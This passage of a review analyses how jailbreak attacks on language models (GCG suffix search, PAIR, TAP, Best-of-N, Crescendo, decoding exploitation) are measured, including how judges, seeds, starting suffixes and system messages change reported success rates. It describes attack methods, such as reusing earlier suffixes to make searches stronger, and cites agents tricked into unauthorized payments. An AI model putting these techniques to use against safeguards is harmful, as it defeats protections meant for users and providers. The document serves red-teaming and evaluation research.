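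The run without a system message, however, scored 30 points below the otherwise identical run with Meta's template, a gap well beyond what 100 requests would produce by chance. Leaving the message out made the model look safer, which may be surprising because developers often use system messages to make a model more careful. Beyer and colleagues do not explain the effect, but they use it to argue that researchers should follow the developer's instructions on system messages.

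### Token sequences that nobody can type

GCG chooses tokens directly, whereas the user of a chat service can only send text, which the tokenizer splits into tokens. The tokenizer cannot produce every sequence of tokens. Suppose a vocabulary contains "lock", "smith" and "locksmith". GCG can place "lock" and "smith" next to each other, but if a user types the same letters, the tokenizer may produce the single token "locksmith". The model then receives a different prompt from the one GCG tested, and the attack may no longer work.

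The usual safeguard is to turn the suffix into text, tokenize that text again and discard the candidate if the tokens have changed. nanoGCG and similar packages check only the suffix, so they miss cases where its first characters merge with the end of the request or its last characters merge with the template. The strict filter in *AdversariaLLM* also catches these merges because it tokenizes the whole conversation at once. A filter must also exclude control tokens, such as the marker that ends the user's turn, because chat services do not let users insert them. Beyer and colleagues found that even widely used packages let some of these tokens through.

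AdversariaLLM measured how often this happens in 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate prompts in total. The new filter rejected 56.4% of the candidates and nanoGCG's rejected 54.7%. The difference affected 94% of the runs, but it averaged only about four of the 250 candidates per run. If these were scattered at random, nearly every run would contain at least one. The error was more serious in some runs, where up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older filters were impossible to type.

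A loose filter can overstate the danger to users of a hosted model, because some of the successful prompts would fail when entered as text. The average effect on the ASR is probably small; in the Llama 3.1 comparison, the two filters gave 78% and 77%. The distinction matters less for someone who runs the model on their own computer, since they can enter any tokens.

Correcting GCG's code can also raise its score. AdversariaLLM's corrected version scored up to 28 points higher than existing code on Llama-2-7B, measured as any-of-K ASR over the search steps on HarmBench's non-copyright requests. The corrections covered the space before the answer, the end-of-turn token and the filter, so much of the gain is probably the whitespace effect again. The same group measured both effects on overlapping sets of requests, so the gain should not count as independent confirmation.

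### Published scores for Llama-2-7B

The table compares the main GCG results for Llama-2-7B Chat. The scores, from 2023 and 2024, show how researchers tested a 2023 model and don't indicate how safe current models are.

| Source | ASR | Requests | Search | Target settings | Answers scored per request | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | 56% | 100 from AdvBench | One suffix per request, 500 steps | Default template | 1 | Refusal phrases |
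| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | 84% | 100 others from AdvBench | One suffix for all, found on 25 requests, 500 steps | Default template | 1 | Refusal phrases |
| Mazeika and colleagues, 2024 | 32.5% | 400 from HarmBench | One suffix per request | Greedy decoding, 512 tokens | 1 | Fine-tuned Llama 2 13B; text matching for copyright |
| Chao and colleagues, 2024 | 3% | 100 from JailbreakBench | One suffix per request, 500 steps | Safety system message, greedy decoding, 150 tokens | 1 | Llama-3-70B |
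| Beyer and colleagues, 2026, space missing | 63% | First 100 from HarmBench | One suffix per request, 250 steps | No system message, greedy decoding, full answer | Up to 250 | HarmBench or StrongREJECT classifier |
| Beyer and colleagues, 2026, space included | 91% | First 100 from HarmBench | One suffix per request, 250 steps | No system message, greedy decoding, full answer | Up to 250 | HarmBench or StrongREJECT classifier |

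The number of scored answers probably explains much of the gap between the last two rows and the rest. Even with the faulty target phrase, Beyer and colleagues got about twice the HarmBench score in 250 steps, half as many as Zou and colleagues used, but they allowed up to 250 tries per request. Similarly, a model that Liao and Sun trained to write GCG-style suffixes reached nearly 100% on Llama-2-7B with 200 suffixes per request.

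Results also depend on how success is judged. Zou and colleagues define success as a reasonable attempt to comply and say that judging this may take a human. In practice, according to HarmBench and JailbreakBench, they searched the answers for refusal phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reproduces such a list, which includes "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "illegal". An answer that contains none of the phrases counts as a success, even if it is nonsense. When Chao and colleagues compared judges with human labels on 300 answers, phrase matching flagged 64% of the harmless answers as successes, compared with 12% for Llama-3-70B. A third of the 300 were replies to harmless requests, which a model has no reason to refuse, so the error rate on real attacks was probably lower.

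Checking answers against a list of refusal phrases also makes the ASR depend on answer length. With greedy decoding, a longer limit only adds text to the same answer, which can add a refusal phrase but never remove one, so the ASR can fall but not rise. Mazeika and colleagues found that the limit alone could change the ASR by up to 30 points, and they standardized the limit at 512 tokens.

Even within HarmBench, the choice of requests has a large effect on GCG's success rate. GCG succeeded on 34.5% of the 200 standard requests and on 58% of the 100 that came with background material, such as a profile of the person an email was meant to persuade. The overall success rate of 32.5% implies a rate of about 3% on the 100 copyright requests, where the model had to reproduce the protected text.

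Harder requests can explain little of GCG's 3% on Llama 2, although Chao and colleagues cite them, along with a more conservative judge, as the main reasons for their low scores. Their test set includes 18 requests from AdvBench. GCG succeeded on one of these, but would have succeeded on about ten at the 56% rate that Zou and colleagues reported. The judge and the system message, which told Llama 2 to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, are more plausible causes. A different attack, which combined a handwritten template with a random search, still reached 90% on Llama 2 with the same requests, judge and system message, using an average of 25 queries per request, so the 3% is a poor measure of how safe the model was.

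Later papers have added more scores but have not settled the matter. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) reports 40% and 41% for GCG on Llama-2-7B, and about 5 points less when the search places its tokens before the request instead of after it. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published AdvBench results of 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%, and suggests the spread is likely due to randomness in GCG. This explanation is doubtful for attacks that search for a separate suffix for each request, because their scores on 100 requests have a standard deviation of at most 5 points across reruns.

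Randomness is a better explanation for the highest number on that list, 88%. It comes from a single suffix, tested on the 25 requests that Zou and colleagues had used to find it. The same suffix scored 84% on 100 new requests, but another seed could have moved both scores together. For attacks on commercial models, Zou and colleagues ran such a search twice with different seeds, but their table shows only the better suffix. In HarmBench, suffixes shared between requests scored 21.2% on Llama-2-7B and separate ones scored 32.5%, whereas Zou and colleagues had found the shared suffix much stronger.

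## Suffix searches started from different strings

GCG starts its search from an initial suffix, by convention a row of exclamation marks. This starting suffix can affect how often the attack succeeds, even though the search can replace every token in it. In *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions*, LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues (2025) obtained success rates between 22% and 100% on Llama-2-7B Chat by changing only the initial suffix.

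A neutral start repeats one symbol, and a random start is a string of randomly drawn tokens. A borrowed start is a suffix that an earlier search found for a different request. Some researchers also write the first suffix by hand.

### Why a search can end in different places

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10^90 possible suffixes of 20 tokens. About 640,000 of these differ from a given suffix by one token, and GCG tests 512 of them at each step. In 500 steps it tests at most 256,000 suffixes, all close to a single path from the starting string.

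The search is also greedy, so it misses swaps that help only in combination. Suppose the loss is 2.0. Replacing the third token alone would raise it to 2.3 and replacing the eighth alone would raise it to 2.2, but replacing both would lower it to 0.5. GCG will make neither swap as long as it has a better candidate. If the starting string already contains one of the two new tokens, a single swap lowers the loss to 0.5. When every candidate is worse than the current suffix, GCG takes the best one anyway, but it may still move among mediocre suffixes until its steps run out.

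### One symbol or another

In *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024) started the search from four different strings, each made of one repeated symbol. The loss fell at different speeds depending on the symbol, but they tested this on only one request.

*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) later compared two attacks on Llama-2-7B Chat, using more requests. The first was I-GCG, Jia and colleagues' improved version of GCG, which can replace several tokens per step and uses a target phrase in which the model calls its own output harmful. The second was a new attack that makes refusals less likely and then penalizes answers that begin as intended but turn out harmless. Xu and colleagues filtered the answers by refusal phrases, then with GPT-4 Turbo, and read the remaining ones themselves.

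| Starting symbol | I-GCG: ASR | I-GCG: average steps | TAO-Attack: ASR | TAO-Attack: average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclamation marks | 65% | 582 | 100% | 243 |
| At signs | 65% | 611 | 95% | 201 |
| Number signs | 60% | 666 | 90% | 326 |

Every rate in the table is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that the test used 20 requests. If so, changing the starting symbol changed the result by one request for I-GCG and by at most two for TAO-Attack. Differences this small could easily be chance, because a new starting string changes the course of the search just as a new seed does. TAO-Attack led by 30 to 35 percentage points with every symbol, so the choice of symbol did not affect the ranking. The number of steps varied more, and TAO-Attack took 62% more steps from number signs than from at signs, although a few slow searches could account for much of that.

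### Borrowed starts

Jia and colleagues noticed that some requests are much easier to break than others. They picked a request about fraud, an easy category, found a suffix for it with I-GCG, and started the searches for all other requests from that suffix. To measure the effect of the starting suffix alone, they used it with ordinary GCG on Llama-2-7B Chat for 50 AdvBench requests. The attack success rate rose from 54% to 68%, and the average step count fell from 510 to 64. A phrase filter, ChatGPT-3.5 and a human reader checked the answers.

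The rise in the ASR amounts to seven requests, which chance could explain. The saving in steps is too large for chance to explain, but the average of 64 must cover only the successful searches, since including the failures would have pushed it above 160. It also leaves out the work of finding the first suffix. That suffix came from I-GCG, a stronger attack than the GCG it was meant to help, so some of the gain may come from I-GCG's other improvements.

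LeVi and colleagues compared more ways of choosing the starting suffix. They ran GCG on 25 HarmBench requests to get one suffix for each. For each of 50 new requests, they started the search either from one of these suffixes chosen at random or from the one with the lowest loss on that request. They also tried starting from a single suffix optimized on all 25 requests together. Each search ran for up to 500 steps, and an answer counted as a success if it contained no refusal phrase.

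| Start | Llama-2-7B: ASR | Llama-2-7B: median steps | Vicuna-7B: ASR | Vicuna-7B: median steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 22% | 340 | 96% | 39 |
| Exclamation marks | 50% | 185 | 98% | 30 |
| One suffix optimized on 25 requests | 58% | 197 | 98% | 1 |
| Borrowed, drawn at random | 78% | 122 | 96% | 12 |
| Borrowed, lowest loss | 100% | 2 | 98% | 3 |

The starting string affected only the search's speed on Vicuna, but on Llama 2 it determined whether the attack looked weak or very strong. The 28-point gap between random tokens and exclamation marks is about three standard errors, so even two uninformative starts can differ by more than chance would suggest. When the search started from the lowest-loss suffix, the attack succeeded on half of the requests within two steps, because the stored suffixes already worked on the new requests or came very close.

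These differences are probably larger than they would be with GCG's usual settings. LeVi and colleagues tested only 16 candidates per step instead of 512, partly to make the effect of the starting string easier to see. A full search therefore covered 8,000 candidates rather than 256,000 and had less chance to recover from a bad start. The refusal-phrase judge was also lenient.

A low initial loss often, but not always, indicates a good starting string. When LeVi and colleagues ranked 18 starting strings for the same request on Llama 2, the median rank correlation between initial loss and steps to success was 0.74. However, random tokens had a lower average initial loss than exclamation marks (1.87 against 2.15) but succeeded less than half as often.

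The rates in both tables, like those of Jia and colleagues, are best read as any-of-K ASRs. All three papers report the number of steps to the first success, so each request had many chances to count as broken during one search.

### Why some suffixes work on many requests

Starting a search from an existing suffix helps only if that suffix is a good one, and finished suffixes vary greatly in how well they work. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each for a single AdvBench request. They then added every suffix to each of 741 requests from AdvBench and StrongREJECT and scored the answers with StrongREJECT's fine-tuned classifier, counting scores of 0.65 or more as successes. Most suffixes succeeded on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest succeeded on 20% to 60%.

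The average also depends on the target model. In a smaller test with ten suffixes for each of three seeds, the average suffix succeeded on 2% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, 11% to Gemma 2 2B and 35% to Qwen2.5 1.5B.

To find out what makes a suffix strong, Ben-Tov and colleagues traced its influence through the model's attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The suffix affects the answer mainly through the chat-template tokens between the user's message and the answer. When they blocked attention from the suffix to those tokens, nearly all of 1,000 previously successful jailbreaks failed. With a GCG suffix, the template tokens receive a lot of information from the suffix and very little from the harmful request, an effect they call hijacking.

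Suffixes that hijacked more strongly tended to have wider reach. The rank correlation was 0.55 over 350 suffixes, which leaves much of the variation in reach unexplained. Rewarding hijacking during the search raised average reach from 11% to 21% on Gemma 2 and from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1. Starting GCG from a handwritten jailbreak mostly had a similar effect, because such text already hijacks the template tokens to some degree.

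LeVi and colleagues offer a related explanation for why borrowing suffixes works. They found that GCG searches for different requests shift the model's internal activations in similar directions, away from refusal, so a suffix that succeeded on an earlier request already produces much of the shift needed for a new one.

Because suffixes differ so much in strength, the results of an attack that starts every search from the same borrowed suffix, as I-GCG does, depend partly on luck in the search that produced it. Adding requests does not average out that luck, and the same is true for a universal suffix. Results on Llama 2 suggest that this can matter, since the suffix optimized on 25 requests together raised the ASR only from 50% to 58%, while suffixes drawn from the stored set raised it to 78%.

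### The Purple Problem

Longer suffixes, extra steps and better starting strings can also affect whether a defense appears to work. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) studied this with a deliberately simple rule that an answer is unsafe if it contains the word "purple". A program can check this without error, so a lenient judge cannot inflate the results.

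Kim and colleagues trained three 7-billion-parameter models to avoid the word: an instruction-tuned Llama, Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat. With their best training method, all three models avoided it on all 285 test questions that invited it. They then ran GCG on ten training questions to find a shared suffix. With such suffixes, each model used the word in at least 96% of its answers to the test questions.

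After the training, the search needed longer suffixes and more steps to succeed. A 20-token suffix and 100 steps had been enough for the instruction-tuned Llama, but the trained version required about 100 tokens and 500 steps. For Llama 2 Chat, Kim and colleagues used a 200-token suffix, 1,500 steps and a handwritten starting string that asked the model to repeat the word in fragments.

Next, Kim and colleagues trained the models on questions that included GCG suffixes. The retrained models resisted every suffix made for the originals. But when the researchers ran GCG again on the retrained models, it broke the instruction-tuned Llama on 91% of questions and Vicuna on all of them. The Llama search now used 300 tokens and 2,300 steps. The Vicuna search needed only 500 steps, half as many as before the extra training.

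Llama 2 Chat was harder to attack. Even with a handwritten start, 200 tokens and 3,000 steps, it produced only odd capitalizations of the word, which did not count. When Kim and colleagues removed the chat template, GCG succeeded on 92% of questions, starting from just a row of exclamation marks. This result is weaker than the other two because users of a hosted chat service usually cannot remove the template.

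Starting from an existing suffix helped against another defense, which placed four examples of refusals before each question. None of the existing suffixes worked on Vicuna with this defense. Kim and colleagues restarted GCG from one of them with the examples in place, and the new suffix jailbroke the model on 93% of questions.

They did not vary the starting string while keeping the length and number of steps fixed, so the experiments cannot show how much the starting string contributed. They say the search can succeed without such changes but is less likely to. One working suffix is enough to refute a claim of robustness, however the search found it.

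### Speed or verdict

A better start raises the ASR only if many searches would otherwise run out of steps. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, tested this on several models with a gradient-free method. They put each request into a handwritten template, added a suffix and randomly changed a few neighboring tokens in it at a time, keeping each change that made the model more likely to begin with "Sure". They allowed up to 10,000 steps and ten restarts for each of 50 AdvBench requests. An answer counted as a success only if GPT-4 gave it the top score of 10.

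| Target | Template alone | With random search | With random search and a borrowed start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |

Starting the search from a reused string raised its success rate on Llama 2 from half of the requests to all of them. On Llama 3, the search always succeeded, so a reused string could only make it faster.

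Starting the search from a borrowed suffix helped little against R2D2, a model that HarmBench's developers had trained against GCG. The ASR was 8% with the template alone and 12% with the search added. Andriushchenko and colleagues then switched to a template that contained an example of a harmful answer, and the ASR rose to 90% without a search and 100% with one. R2D2 had learned to refuse requests followed by a suffix, so the form of the prompt mattered more than the starting suffix.

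More steps do not always make up for a poor start. In the main experiment by Xu and colleagues, I-GCG started from a borrowed suffix and broke every request on Llama-2-7B Chat within 500 steps. From a neutral start, it reached 68% even with 1,000 steps. On Mistral-7B, the ASR fell from 100% to 80%. Finding the borrowed suffix took 1,000 steps, but this adds only about 20 steps per request when spread over about 50 requests.

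The same experiment shows that the choice of starting string can hide a difference between attacks. With borrowed starts, I-GCG and TAO-Attack both scored 100% on Llama 2. From a neutral start, TAO-Attack scored 92% and I-GCG 68%. A neutral start is therefore better for comparing search methods on a model that borrowed suffixes break easily. A borrowed start is more relevant to judging the model's safety, since a real attacker can reuse any suffix that has worked before.

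## Four attacks rerun with five random seeds

Attackers without access to a model's weights cannot use gradients to search for suffixes, so they repeatedly rewrite the request and resend it, and each attempt involves chance. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) of Qualcomm reran four such attacks with five seeds each: Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo. The targets were Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters and two other open models with about 1 billion each. The judges were two sizes of Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that labels text safe or unsafe. Changing the seed usually moved the attack success rate by at most 20 percentage points, while changing the judge's settings moved it by up to 54.

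### How the attacks use randomness

Best-of-N randomly scrambles letters, changes capitals and alters characters in a request, and tries a new version whenever one fails. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) allowed up to 10,000 versions of each of 159 HarmBench requests and sampled the answers at temperature 1. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at least one version succeeded for 78% of the requests, compared with 0.6% for one try at each unaltered request. GPT-4o judged the answers, and people reviewed those it flagged.

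Prompts found this way often fail when they are sent again. When Hughes and colleagues sent their successful prompts another 100 times at temperature 1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer 46% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 15% of the time. The search stops at the first success, so it tends to pick prompts that succeeded by chance.

Rerunning the whole attack many times would have been expensive, so Hughes and colleagues used a single run to estimate how much its results vary. They repeatedly sampled tries from the record of that run, without replacement, and recalculated the ASR. This works for small budgets. But at the full 10,000 tries, every sample contains the whole record, so the ASR cannot change and the error bar shrinks to zero. A real rerun would make new tries, and a request that took 9,000 tries to succeed in the first run might fail on all of them.

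Estimates of this kind also assume that the tries differ. An attack that sends an identical prompt at temperature 0 may get the same answer every time, so 100 tries give little more information than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends dividing the number of distinct answers by the number of tries. In its main experiments, rerun with the target's temperature set to 1, the median of this ratio was 0.97 or higher.

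PAIR gets its randomness mainly from the model that writes the attacks. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) ran this attacker at temperature 1 and the target at temperature 0. The attacker reads the target's reply before writing its next prompt, so a different first prompt can change everything that follows. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) likewise notes that each PAIR run with a new seed ends with a different best attack.

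In TAP, the attacker produces several rewrites at each step. An evaluator model discards unpromising rewrites before they reach the target, then scores the target's answers and keeps only the rewrites that score highest (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, *Tree of Attacks*, 2023). PAIR is the special case of TAP with one rewrite per step and no pruning. If the evaluator's scores are noisy, TAP may discard a branch that would have succeeded.

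Crescendo begins with a harmless question on the subject and builds each new question on the target's last answer. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) had GPT-4 write the questions for up to ten rounds. When the target refused, their program removed the question from the conversation and tried another. They set every model's temperature to 0.5 and ran the attack ten times per request, because an unusual early answer can redirect the rest of the conversation.

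### Counting only unanimous verdicts

Monteuuis and colleagues propose a measure called Consistency for Attack Success (CAS). A prompt counts as a success only if all of k repeated checks find the answer harmful:

CAS = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_k,

where each r is 1 for a harmful verdict and 0 for a safe one. One safe verdict makes the product zero. The ASR is then the share of prompts with a CAS of 1.

Requiring every check to find harm is the opposite of an any-of-K ASR, which needs only one harmful verdict. If each check independently finds harm with probability q, all k checks find harm with probability q^k. For q = 0.5 and ten checks, the probability that all find harm is 0.1%, and the probability that at least one does is 99.9%. As the number of checks grows, the unanimous rule eventually counts only prompts that never fail, while the any-of-K rule counts every prompt that can ever succeed.

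An average success rate doesn't determine the share of requests that succeed at least once in K runs (any-of-K) or in all K runs (unanimous). On GPT-4, Crescendo succeeded in 56.2% of runs over 50 AdvBench requests, and 98% of the requests succeeded at least once in ten runs, with GPT-4 as the judge. Given these figures, the share that succeeded all ten times could have been anything from 0% to 50%. The any-of-K figure is more relevant if a single harmful answer is enough to cause damage, while the unanimous figure matters more to someone who wants to share a prompt that works every time.

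However, the repeated checks by Monteuuis and colleagues appear to measure how consistently the judge scores a single answer, not whether a prompt works every time. With the judge at temperature 0, the ASR was exactly the same for one check and for ten. The target's temperature was 0.5, so if it had written a new answer for each check, some prompts would probably have failed and the ASR would have dropped. Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, tested the prompts themselves by sending them again.

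### The judge's temperature

If a judge labels a certain answer harmful 80% of the time at temperature 1, it will do so more often at lower temperatures, which favor the more probable label, and every time at temperature 0.

| Judge temperature | Chance that one verdict is harmful | Chance that all ten are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 55% |
| 1 | 80% | 11% |

Monteuuis and colleagues saw large drops of this kind in 11 combinations of attack, target and judge. At a judge temperature of 0.5, requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points. PAIR's ASR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the ten-verdict ASR by 15 to 54 points. Crescendo's fell the most, from 86% to 32%.

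The paper contradicts itself on the direction of this effect. In the introduction, Monteuuis and colleagues write that a higher judge temperature inflates the ASR from a single verdict by up to 54 points. In the results, they report the 54 points as a drop in the ASR from ten unanimous verdicts. The drop is more plausible, because a judge that labels an answer safe at temperature 0 has less than a 0.1% chance of calling it harmful ten times in a row at temperature 1. Noise can therefore add almost no unanimous successes, but it can remove many. With a single verdict, noise could move the ASR in either direction, depending on how many borderline answers lie on each side of the cut-off.

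They also describe the ASR from a single verdict as biased upward. That is true if unanimity is the right standard, but requiring it can exclude answers that are probably harmful. At temperature 1, the answer in the table would fail the ten-verdict test 89% of the time, yet at least six of the ten verdicts would be harmful 97% of the time. A majority vote would reduce the noise without requiring unanimity. A single verdict at temperature 0 gives the same label as a very large vote and takes one judge call instead of ten. Neither method corrects a judge that is consistently wrong.

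Repeated verdicts are more useful during the search, when they determine whether the attack stops. If each verdict had an independent 1% chance of being a false alarm, a Best-of-N search that stopped at the first flag would find a false success after about 100 tries on average, even if the target never gave a harmful answer. Requiring ten harmful verdicts would practically rule this out. Monteuuis and colleagues found that this stricter rule raised the final ten-verdict ASR by 12 to 30 points, because the search continued until it found a prompt that passed.

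The judge's temperature during the search mattered most for Best-of-N with the larger Llama Guard, where it changed the final ASR by up to 30 points. For the other combinations, the effect was at most 8 points. Best-of-N can make up to 10,000 tries, which gives a noisy judge many chances to err.

Other studies agree that temperature affects how often a judge repeats its verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites tests in which judges did so more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found two Qwen judges about equally inconsistent at every temperature from 0.1 to 0.9, but it measured contradictions among a judge's preferences between answers. A judge that always preferred whichever answer came first would contradict itself when the order changed, yet give the same verdict every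 time it saw the answers in the same order.

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) used temperature 0 in most of its tests to make verdicts repeatable, but a commercial model's answers may still vary at that setting. When Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two Claude models ten times each at temperature 0, the exact-match rate was 98.5% for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. A one-word verdict would probably change less often than a whole answer.

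### Ten requests or a thousand

In most combinations, the highest and lowest results from the five seeds were at most 20 points apart. The gap was 50 points for Best-of-N when the larger Llama Guard was the judge and ten verdicts had to agree. Monteuuis and colleagues attribute part of this gap to their test set of only ten requests, where one changed outcome moves the ASR by 10 points.

In their appendix, however, they calculate confidence intervals for 1,000 requests and five seeds. The figure of 1,000 cannot be right if the requests are a subset of JailbreakBench, as they say, because JailbreakBench has only 100. Ten requests also fit the results better, because with five seeds they give 50 outcomes. Every average would then be a multiple of 2%, and nearly all the rates and differences in the paper are even numbers.

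How to interpret the seed results depends on the size of the test set. For an average ASR of a over n requests with independent outcomes, the standard deviation between runs is at most √(a(1−a)/n). This limit shrinks as a approaches 0% or 100% because few outcomes can then change between runs. The table gives the limit in percentage points.

| Average ASR | 10 requests | 100 requests | 1,000 requests |
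|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.8 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 9.5 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The gap between the best and worst of five runs is about 2.3 standard deviations on average. With ten requests and an ASR of 90%, chance alone could produce a gap of about 22 points, so the study's 20-point gap is unremarkable. Even a 50-point gap would not be extraordinary. If the attack had a 50% chance of succeeding on each request, the best and worst of five runs on ten requests would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

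With 1,000 requests, if chance affected each request independently, the gap would typically be no more than 4 points. A gap of 20 points would show that a seed shifts many requests at once. The data do not support that conclusion if the test set had only ten requests.

The confidence intervals also depend on the number of outcomes. An ASR of 86% from 5,000 independent outcomes has a margin of error of about 1 point. With 50 outcomes, the interval runs from about 74% to 93%. That is probably still too narrow, because five runs on one request give less information about new requests than runs on five different ones.

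### A small spread near 100% and a large one on a few tasks

Two other studies report very different spreads, mostly because their success rates and numbers of tasks differ. In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) trained a small model on 1,686 GCG suffixes to write new ones. They tried 100 of its suffixes on each of 100 AdvBench requests, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b judged the results. Against Llama-2-13B Chat, at least one of the 100 suffixes succeeded for an average of 98.6% of requests over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

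The ASR was too close to 100% to vary much between seeds. At 98.6% on 100 requests, the standard deviation could be at most 1.2 points if each request succeeded or failed independently. In single runs, the ASR was 5% with one suffix per request, 48% with 15 and 96% with 100. With 15 suffixes, the standard deviation could have been as high as 5 points, but Rajput and Subramanyam repeated the test only with 100.

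The runs also used the same trained model, so the seeds changed only which suffixes it produced. Retraining could produce a model that writes better or worse suffixes for every request. The standard deviation of 1.1 points does not include this variation.

He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SEA*, tested AI agents that can make payments and look up passwords for a user. GPT-5.4 played a fraudster, for example by posing as the user's mother and asking for money. An attack succeeded if the agent made an unauthorized payment or leaked sensitive information. Software logs recorded both, so there was no noise from a judge model. The table shows the six combinations they ran three times. They do not give the number of tasks in each, but the figures are consistent with ten for social apps and six for agents with their own spending allowance.

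| Agent under attack | Tasks | Mean ASR | Standard deviation, in points | Successes that fit these figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Social apps | 13.3% | 5.8 | 1, 1 and 2 of 10 |
| GLM-5 | Social apps | 13.3% | 5.8 | 1, 1 and 2 of 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | Social apps | 53.3% | 11.5 | 4, 6 and 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | Agent's allowance | 33.3% | 0.0 | 2, 2 and 2 of 6 |
| GLM-5 | Agent's allowance | 11.1% | 9.6 | 0, 1 and 1 of 6 |
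| Qwen3-8B | Agent's allowance | 38.9% | 9.6 | 2, 2 and 3 of 6 |

The largest standard deviation, 11.5 points, comes from a difference of only two tasks. The standard deviation of zero is weak evidence of stability, since three runs on six tasks can easily agree by chance.

He and colleagues argue that results over the whole benchmark are steadier. This is plausible, because with 160 tasks per language, the standard deviation is at most about 4 points if chance affects each task independently. But that is still too much variation to separate the two best models on the Chinese tasks. The ASR was 16.9% for GPT-6 and 18.1% for GPT-5.4, a difference of two tasks.

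### Whether rankings need several seeds

Monteuuis and colleagues advise averaging over at least three seeds to estimate an ASR, but say a paper that only ranks attacks need not report its seeds. In their tests, PAIR ranked first, TAP second and Best-of-N third whether they required one verdict or ten, and the order of the combinations also stayed the same across seeds.

This advice is reasonable for large gaps but risky for small ones. Suppose one attack has a 90% chance of succeeding on any request and another has an 80% chance. In a single run on ten requests, the weaker attack would come out ahead about 16% of the time and tie another 21%. With 100 requests, it would come out ahead only about 2% of the time. To judge whether a ranking is reliable, a reader needs the number of requests, the number of runs and the spread between runs, while which seeds the researchers used matters much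 less.

A ranking that holds across seeds can still change with the targets or settings. Mehrotra and colleagues found that TAP reached an ASR of 90% and PAIR 60% against GPT-4 on the AdvBench subset, with GPT-4 also as the judge. TAP used an average of 29 queries and PAIR used 38. Monteuuis and colleagues instead found PAIR ahead of TAP on small open models, with Llama Guard as the judge.

The scoring rule can also change how attacks rank. Russinovich and colleagues compared five attacks on GPT-4. PAIR came second by average success over ten runs, with 40%, but fourth by the share of requests on which at least one run succeeded, with 76%. The two attacks that overtook it averaged 37% and 36%. PAIR succeeded on fewer requests than these two did, but tended to succeed on them repeatedly.

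PAIR's published scores also show that other choices can matter more than the seed. Chao and colleagues reported 88% for PAIR on Vicuna-13B with up to 90 queries per request and Llama Guard as the judge. JailbreakBench reported 69% for the same model, requests and query limit with Llama-3-70B as the judge. That 19-point gap is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance and more likely to be due to the change of judge.

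The instructions given to PAIR's attacker model also matter. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* reports tests of PAIR with several templates for these instructions, one stream and up to three rounds. Counting a request as broken if any template worked raised the ASR over the best single template by 19 points on Mistral-7B and 18 points on Qwen3-0.6B. Some of this gain may come from the extra tries. Running the best template as many times as there were templates, with a new seed each time, would show how much of the gain comes from varying the template.

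*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls* offers a better way to compare conditions than relying on one seed. It resamples both the PAIR runs and the 60 test items 10,000 times, using the same items for every condition, and recalculates the difference each time. The resulting interval accounts for chance variation in both the search and the choice of items. It does not account for variation across attacker models, because the three in the study stay fixed.

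Monteuuis and colleagues did not test gradient attacks or commercial models, so their advice may not apply to either. They left out commercial models because testing them would probably violate the providers' terms of service. The open models they attacked have relatively weak safety training, and PAIR's 96% ASR left little room for variation. The same attack could vary more between seeds on a better-defended model with an ASR near 50%. With a universal GCG suffix, one seed affects every request, so a single run could rank two attacks in the wrong order even on thousands of requests.

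## Generation exploitation: decoding settings or more tries

One attack can look stronger than another because it had more tries. In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) described an attack that leaves the request unchanged and alters only the decoding settings. They reported an attack success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, which runs a compute-intensive search for suffixes. But their attack could succeed with any of 392 answers per request, while GCG had only one.

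### Temperature, top-k and top-p

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score z. The software then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T),

where T is the temperature. A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores, so the most probable token wins more often, and a high temperature narrows them. The formula has no value at T = 0, so the software simply takes the most probable token.

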